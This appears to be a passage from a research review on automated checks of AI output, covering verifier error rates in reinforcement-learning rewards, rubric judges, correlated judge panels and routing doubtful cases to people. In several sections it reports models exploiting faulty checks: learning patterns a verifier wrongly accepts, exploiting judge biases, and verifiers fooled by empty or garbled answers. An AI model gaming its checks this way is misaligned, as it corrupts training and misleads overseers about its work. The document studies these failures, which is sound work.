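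Legal authorities can also conflict. In a dispute over interest on money that lawyers hold for clients, three judges of a US appeals court ruled that using the interest for charity automatically counted as taking the clients' property. A larger group of judges from the same court overruled them, but Westlaw's tool gave the first ruling as the court's position. To get this right, a checker has to identify which ruling prevails as well as what each one held.

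Invented sources become harder to detect once other people copy them. The University of Eastern Finland reports that some of the fabricated references in the Lancet audit already appear in other articles, including systematic reviews that inform medical care. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for research, has a growing number of entries that papers cite but that lead to no real publication. Their own method would count an invented work as real if enough authors had copied it, because it accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title.

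Courts can make a false citation harder to detect when they expose it. A judge who condemns an invented case usually has to name it, so a text search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* can now lead to a real judgment that mentions it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases represent such authorities. A checker has to find the cited opinion itself in an official record, not just other documents that mention it.

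## Training experiments: checks used as rewards

When developers use a check to train a model, the model may learn to repeat whatever the check wrongly accepts. The check's mistakes can then spread further than a journal's failure to catch an invented reference, which results in one faulty paper.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. RLVR became popular in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks.

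Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the average from each reward r and divides by the standard deviation σ, which is 0.43 here:

$$A=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

The two passing answers get 1.73 each and the six failing ones get −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight answers pass or all fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

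### Matching an answer to a key

In mathematics, the checking program normally compares the model's final answer with a reference key. The table shows the steps it may take when the key is 1/2. Many programs use only some of these steps.

| Step | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the final answer in the text | Takes "0.5." from the end of the solution |
| Normalise | Removes spaces, stray punctuation and formatting | "0.5." becomes "0.5" |
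| Compare as text | Tests whether the characters are identical | "0.5" and "1/2" don't match |
| Compare as numbers | Calculates both values and allows a small difference, the tolerance | Both are 0.5, so the answer passes |
| Compare as formulas | Uses algebra software to test whether the two are equal | Not needed for 1/2, but it would match x(x + 1) with x² + x |

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to four sets of mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with people's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was above 99% for all three on answers from a strong model. Recall, the share of right answers that are accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, according to Gupta and Joshi, so β was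 between 7% and 14%. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the right answers. Rules written for numbers and formulas have trouble with units, for example when the key is "3 hours" and the model answers "180 minutes".

Many rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that don't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Every rejection is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to label the answers. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers, so a model's reported score can depend on settings that papers rarely mention.

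These percentages aren't error rates for real answers, because models don't write all the variants equally often. The test also wasn't exactly the same for all four configurations, because Xin exempted each one from formats outside its stated scope.

One of the four used algebra software. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, which it could not read, and accepted the rest. Because it had a tolerance of one part in 10,000, it also accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. This tolerance would suit a measured quantity, but in a counting problem an answer that is off by one is wrong.

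A match also doesn't show that the reasoning behind an answer is sound. *Cliff* (2026) compared an answer checker with a language model that also judged the reasoning. The two agreed on 85% to 90% of answers during training. In some of the disagreements, the answer matched but the language model rejected the reasoning.

### Errors in the keys

The answer key may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that wrong references affect 11% of solutions in HumanEval, and another study that found labelling errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

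The harm from a wrong answer key depends on which wrong answers the model gives. If the key lists 12 but the right answer is 14, the check wrongly rejects 14 and wrongly accepts 12, but it correctly rejects 9 or 20. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers used the model's own most common answer as the key. Only 37% of these keys were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key.

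A wrong answer key does more damage if it contains a mistake that the model often makes. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, describes experiments in which wrong keys lowered test accuracy by more than 9%. According to Gupta and Joshi, these wrong keys came from the model's own errors. The loss grew from 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work found a loss of only 5% with keys that were supposedly all wrong, but many of those keys turned out to be right.

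### The factor J

Errors in a check weaken the signal that the model learns from, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. A right answer passes with probability 1 − β, so that is its average reward. The average reward of a wrong answer is α. The difference is

$$J=(1-\beta)-\alpha=1-\alpha-\beta$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. For a perfect check J is 1, and for α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 it is 0.7.

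Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are right. The average reward over all answers is p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, which equals α + pJ. Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of answer gives

$$\text{right: } J(1-p)\qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -Jp$$

With p = 0.6 and a perfect check, these are 0.4 and −0.6. With J = 0.7, they shrink to 0.28 and −0.42, so the signal has the same direction but is 70% as strong.

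GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes this somewhat. The signal is 71% as strong as with a perfect check at p = 0.6, but only 52% as strong at p = 0.13, because false acceptances make the rewards vary much more when right answers are rare.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

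$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is above zero, p rises towards 1, and errors in the check only make this take longer. If J is zero, as when a check passes half of all answers at random, training has no direction. If J is below zero, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse until it gives only wrong answers. The formula also implies that a model which never gets a question right (p = 0) can't start learning it, however good the check is.

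### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python tasks. They randomly changed the test suites' verdicts to produce chosen values of α and β. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of tasks on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| α | β | J | Tasks solved after training |
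|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the sign of J. They don't show that a model with a poor check would eventually catch up, because every run stopped after the same number of steps.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In the formula, the difference comes from σ. If the model solves a task 13% of the time, a check with α = 0 and β = 0.7 passes 4% of the answers, all of them right, while a check with α = 0.7 and β = 0 passes 74%, most of them wrong. The rewards vary more with the second check, so σ is larger and the predicted learning is less than half as fast.

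Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and flipped the rewards for some of them, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right answer earned nothing. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. With half of the questions flipped, J is zero, and training failed as predicted.

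Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training. In their view, many wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm to a model that already reasons well. To test this, they rewarded phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning without checking the answers. Qwen's accuracy peaked at 70.21% and later declined.

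Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even random rewards raised the scores of some Qwen models on MATH-500, and attributes much of the apparent gain to recall. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers showed one Qwen model the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Recall may not explain all of the gain, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped Llama on some logic tasks where it already did well. The 72.02% is therefore good evidence that a poor check can bring out an ability a model already has, but weaker evidence that it can teach a new one.

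Tolerance for errors also varies by subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reward labels corrupted, but did worse on graph problems once 50% were corrupted.

The prediction that errors only slow learning assumes that nothing else limits it. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point towards the original model, so more training doesn't make up for the errors. This may help explain why random flips lowered performance by as much as 30.7 percentage points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used such a penalty. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the setup also lacked a common safeguard against large updates.

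Developers who know α and β can correct the rewards by replacing each reward r with (r − α)/J. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0, just as with a perfect check. The corrected rewards vary more, especially when J is small. Developers must also apply the correction after GRPO has compared the answers, or the comparison cancels it. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, such corrections raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points, but a related correction failed when the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes.

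### Errors that depend on the answer

When researchers flip rewards at random, the model can't influence which answers receive the wrong reward, but real checks tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They studied them by building faults into a check on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can calculate exactly. With an accurate check, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%.

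Systematic false rejections mostly delayed improvement. When the check rejected right answers in one common format, the models switched to another format and then improved as usual, even if the check had rejected almost every right answer at first. But if a check rejects every right answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

False acceptances did lasting damage. In one experiment, the check accepted answers that were only close to correct. The sum above is 79.637, so with a tolerance of 10%, anything from 71.7 to 87.6 would pass. By about step 50 of 500, the models had learned to get close enough that almost every answer passed. Nearly all the rewards were then equal, so training stalled.

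Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This made the check strictly more accurate at the start, yet the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate every time.

In other experiments, the check passed any answer worded in a certain way, right or wrong. When answers with that wording were usually better than average, accuracy levelled off, in one case at 64.3%. When they were usually worse and the wording was common from the start, training reinforced bad answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% in the worst case, compared with 85.6% with an accurate check. When the answers were usually worse but the wording was rare, it mostly disappeared.

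A value of J measured before training could not have predicted these results. The formula may still hold at each step, but α rises towards 1 as the model learns which outputs pass, and J then falls to zero or below. Using an exact check every tenth step mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

These faults were designed to be easy to study, and ordinary weaknesses may do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real test suites known to be weak. The weak tests rewarded 8.82% of the programs even though stronger tests rejected them, and close to half of those programs were actually wrong. The share did not grow during training, and accuracy on separate tasks was about the same as with stronger tests. The models apparently did not find a fault in the tests that was easy to exploit.

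Language models used as checks seem more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. They then trained this verifier further, which raised its recall on stored answers from 0.49 to 0.62, but it worked less well as a source of rewards. The model in training learned to produce patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, so its rewards kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The model's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original verifier.

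### Rubric scores as rewards

A rubric can supply the reward for medical advice and other tasks without a single right answer. A language-model judge marks each criterion, and the training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average. If four answers to a patient's question score 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.55, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely.

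Models trained with better rubrics perform better. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, models scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics whose writers had seen reference answers, and 32.0 when the writers had not. In another experiment, reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out did much less harm. The difference between reversing and omitting criteria resembles that between a negative J and a small positive one.

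Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) traced how rubric scores can diverge from actual quality during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Mahmoud's team compared a weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria with those of a panel of leading language models. The judge had an α of 10.3% and a β of 6.8%, for a respectable J of 0.83. As training went on, the judge marked more criteria as met, but the share of these new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

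A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. The rubric probably left out qualities that these judges valued. Because the judges were language models, their preferences are only indirect evidence of what a doctor would have preferred. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* also ranked answers differently with and without a rubric, which makes the result more believable.

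Such problems may take a while to appear. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave a judge eight known biases. The models being trained exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and tended to take longer to exploit biases unrelated to the task. A short trial run could therefore fail to reveal a judge's flaws.

### Why a check's accuracy changes during training

A check's overall accuracy can change even if α and β stay the same. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the check judges 80.5% of answers correctly when the model is right 5% of the time, and 86% when the model is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises only because the model gives more right answers, which this check judges more accurately than wrong ones.

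The error rates can also change, because a better model writes different answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve harder problems with answers that are harder to match. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a judge without a key accepted (α) rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them became stronger, presumably because the remaining mistakes were more convincing. That study compared different models outside training, so it doesn't show that checks with a key get worse at the same rate.

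Estimates of α and β also depend on the answers researchers use to measure them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives an α of 21.6% and a β of 32.4% for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers. For the same model, Gupta and Joshi quote 2.0% and 39.2%, taken from a later version of that work, which measured α on artificially created wrong answers. J is 0.46 with the first pair of figures and 0.59 with the second.

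For these reasons, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. Its researchers trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, using a separate checking program for each statement, and one researcher judged 177 of the models' outputs by hand. This researcher agreed with the programs on 99 of the 101 accepted outputs and 74 of the 76 rejected ones. The team found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the programs. But with a sample this small, the true share of wrong outputs among those accepted could be as high as about 7%.

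## Surveys and experiments on combining checks

A team that can't make one check accurate enough can add another, and most people who build agents seem to do so. Pan and colleagues collected their interviews and survey responses between April and November 2025. Every survey question was optional, and 31 of the 86 respondents with agents in production or pilot use answered the one about checking methods. They could choose several and chose about two on average.

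| Method | Respondents (of 31) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 23 | 74% |
| Language-model judges and other model-based checks | 16 | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 13 | 42% |
| Cross-referencing | 12 | 39% |

Twelve of the 16 respondents who used model-based checks also used human review. When the researchers included prototypes and research systems, human review was somewhat less common and automated methods were more common.

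Pan and colleagues suggest that rules came third because work such as customer support and human resources requires judgement that simple rules can't supply. That is plausible, but the questionnaire didn't mention compilers or tests, so some coding teams that run a test suite on every change may not have ticked the box for rules.

The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 31, a result of 74% would be compatible with a true share between about 57% and 86%, and the gap between rules and cross-referencing is a single respondent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through a Berkeley summit on agents, professional meetings and social media. They acknowledge a bias towards experienced teams with successful agents. The answers also don't show how accurate the methods are.

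### From cheap checks to people

If an output has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects the cost but not the final verdict. In the heat-pump example, a program can run the script and open both links in seconds. If the script crashes, nobody needs to pay for a claim-by-claim comparison with sources, which in the DeepFact study cost about $230 for a report with 200 claims. A grader can then apply the rubric to the remaining reports, and the energy engineer can read the ones the grader was unsure about.

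In seven of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, a language-model judge assessed the agent's responses while the agent was in service. The software accepted a response if the judge's confidence was above a set threshold and sent it to an expert otherwise. Experts also checked a random sample of the accepted responses, for example 5%.

The random sample catches few errors. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 responses a day, the judge accepts 800, and 16 of those are wrong. Experts who check 5% of the 800 read 40 responses, and on 44% of days they will find no errors. But over 20 days they will find about 16 errors among 800 responses, which is enough for a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. Without the sample, the team would have to rely on complaints to learn about errors in responses that the judge accepted with confidence.

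One of these teams automates insurance claims. Its agent follows a fixed sequence of steps: looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks. No program can settle medical necessity, so the team learns of errors late. Another team uses an agent to move code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large data sets. The agent works in a copy of the production environment, and the team merges its code only after automatic verification. Of the 20 teams, only this one lets an agent explore freely, probably because it can find most mistakes before they do any harm.

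In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some of the teams interviewed let an agent only read data and propose actions, which engineers then carried out. Three teams had tried to fit their agents into their existing automated tests but struggled, because the agents' behaviour varied from run to run and a program couldn't easily judge the results.

Reference data was also scarce. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with known answers. One team that built such a set spent months on the first 40 or so scenarios, then six more months reaching roughly 100.

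### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each have the error rates used in earlier examples, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and an answer must pass both. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A right answer passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so β rises to 0.19. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, adding the second leaves both error rates unchanged.

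Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. If φ is the correlation between the two verdicts on wrong answers, the combined false acceptance rate is

$$\alpha_{\text{both}}=\alpha^2+\varphi\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

With φ = 0.39, this gives 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 0.10. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. The same correlation applies to the verdicts on right answers.

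| Arrangement | α | β | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.20 | 0.10 | 540 | 80 | 12.9% |
| Both must pass, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.19 | 486 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Both must pass, correlation of 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 507 | 41 | 7.5% |
| Both must pass, identical errors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 540 | 80 | 12.9% |
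| Either may pass, independent errors | 0.36 | 0.01 | 594 | 144 | 19.5% |

Two checks can also accept fewer wrong outputs than independent checks would if they detect different faults. Suppose half of the wrong heat-pump reports have a faulty script and the other half use the wrong electricity price. Tests catch 80% of the faulty scripts but none of the wrong prices, and a source check does the reverse. Each check alone accepts 60% of the wrong reports. Together they accept only 20%, whereas two independent checks, each with an α of 0.6, would accept 36%. Combining a test suite with a source check is therefore usually better than adding more tests of the same kind.

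### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often ask several language models to judge an output and accept the majority verdict, hoping that models from different companies will make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

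The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges k and this correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

Averaging nine such judges removes about as much random error as averaging two independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because five already give 1.96 effective votes on average, and with this correlation no number of judges could give more than about 2.6.

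The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of sentences the best model beat the panel. A team would need some labelled answers to identify the best model, but it needs those anyway to measure the panel's accuracy.

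Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and each question has a fixed answer, the figure was 1.99.

The usual remedies for shared errors did little. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more alike. Methods that weight the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Gupta and Joshi cite a different method, CARE, which models the shared causes of judges'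 errors and beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so better weighting may still help in some settings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training (0.36 to 0.39). Treating the votes as independent can also mislead researchers. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses, a test that counted every vote separately gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

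Neither study used agents' work, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended answers or code review. Peng and colleagues did test judges on agents' work and found that the three best shared 16% of their errors on research reports. By comparison, independent judges that are each wrong 5% of the time would share less than 3% of their combined errors.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

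Disagreement between judges can still show which pairs a person should review. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. If people reviewed every disputed pair and always found the right label, they would correct about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, by reviewing 68% of the pairs. Reviewing the same number of pairs at random would catch 68% of the errors.

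This is an improvement, but it is expensive and would still miss the 29 errors on which all the judges agreed. A team could reduce the cost by sending people only the most disputed cases, but then it would miss more errors. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), which Kohli cites, instead uses one model's confidence to decide when to ask a person and gives a mathematical guarantee about agreement with people. Pan and colleagues don't report how many errors got past the confidence thresholds of the teams they interviewed, or what the reviews cost.

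Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on models trained on their own most common answers. Such training can reinforce a shared mistake until accuracy collapses. Providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented this when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random. The result concerns training, but it suggests that people with limited time should choose their cases carefully.

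Disagreement between a program and a judge may be more informative than disagreement between judges, because programs and judges work so differently. Wei and colleagues used such disagreements to find faults in 76 of their end-state checks for desktop programs. Comparing the results takes little extra work if both checks already run, and people need to investigate only the conflicts.

### A second look at rejected answers

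Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. It therefore makes sense to accept whatever the rules accept and have a language model recheck only the rest. This "either may pass" arrangement works here because the rules rarely accept wrong answers (α is close to zero).

Huang and colleagues used such a hybrid in their training experiments, where a model of only 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. On one set of mathematics problems, the model accepted half of the right answers that the rules had rejected, and 70% of the answers it accepted were right. The wrong answers it let in did little harm overall because the rules had already accepted most of the right answers. Recall rose by about 3 points, while precision stayed above 98%. The model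 alone could have lower recall than the hybrid, because small models sometimes overcomplicated simple cases that the rules would have accepted.

The hybrid also worked better as a source of training rewards. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0% after training with the rules alone and 57.3% after training with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but training longer with the rules alone did not match its results. On general science questions, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

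Gupta and Joshi report that a similar system, TinyV, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for only 6% more time per training step. Its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers, which matters because any wrong answer that fools the second check gets through. Huang and colleagues tried to fool various models with empty characters and garbled text. This worked in up to 77.9% of cases on models that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict, but much less often on models that gave only a verdict. The rules would have rejected these answers, so the hybrid was weaker against them than the rules alone. Filtering out empty or garbled answers before they reach the model would stop the crudest attacks.

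A strict check can also come second, as in a system that Gupta and Joshi describe. The system selects an answer by a vote among a model's attempts, then tries to prove that answer in Lean. The proof step is the pipeline with 84.5% precision from the section on machine-checked proofs. Even so, training with rewards from this system worked almost as well as training with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks with these rewards and 35.56% with the true answers.

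### Deciding which requirements a program can check

Before checks can be layered, someone must decide which requirements code can settle. In the experiment by Rhodes described in the first section, language models agreed on clear cases but often disagreed about regulatory texts. The experiment covered 832 conditions, including the rules of a credit agent already in use. Four models labelled each condition under several sets of instructions, producing about 22,000 labels.

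The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a model assigns a comparison of two dates to a judge, the firm pays for an unnecessary model call. If it assigns code to determine whether a conflict of interest is "material", the code might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict. The software never marks these cases as doubtful, so they never reach a person.

No model was reliably cautious about labelling judgement conditions as checkable by code. GPT-4o gave that label to only 1% of those in the regulatory texts, but to 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. The newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later reached 92% on the credit agent's rules. These rules probably look mechanical because they name database fields. For example, one rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can read the field, but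 the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded.

When all four models called a condition in the regulatory texts checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but requiring all four to agree found only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, the models tended to make the same mistake, and accuracy on these unanimous labels fell to 83%. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the regulatory texts, but the new agreements were often wrong. The models correctly labelled 57.7% of the 71 conditions on which they newly agreed, whereas labelling all 71 checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

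Rhodes then tried testing the code instead of trusting the label. A model writes a check for each condition, and the system admits the check only if it meets several requirements:

- it reads fields that the agent can't write;
- its verdict can change when those fields change;
- its verdict stays the same when someone rewords the record;
- it does more than pass the whole question back to a model.

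On the credit agent's 73 conditions, this admitted 20 checks, three of them wrongly, because their conditions needed judgement. Unanimous agreement had admitted 41, seven of them wrongly for the same reason. The share of checks admitted correctly rose only from 83% to 85%, while the number of conditions left for a judge rose from 32 to 53. A check can also meet all the requirements but cover only part of a rule, as happened with one three-clause rule.

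The evidence on agents' rules is limited because it comes from one agent, only 24 of the 73 conditions needed judgement, and the test records were artificial. The disagreement on regulatory text is better established, since it also appeared on 53 rules for brokers that a person had sorted without seeing the models' labels. A firm with a few dozen rules can avoid the problem by having an expert sort them once. That is much harder for a firm subject to thousands of regulatory requirements, each of which may contain several conditions.
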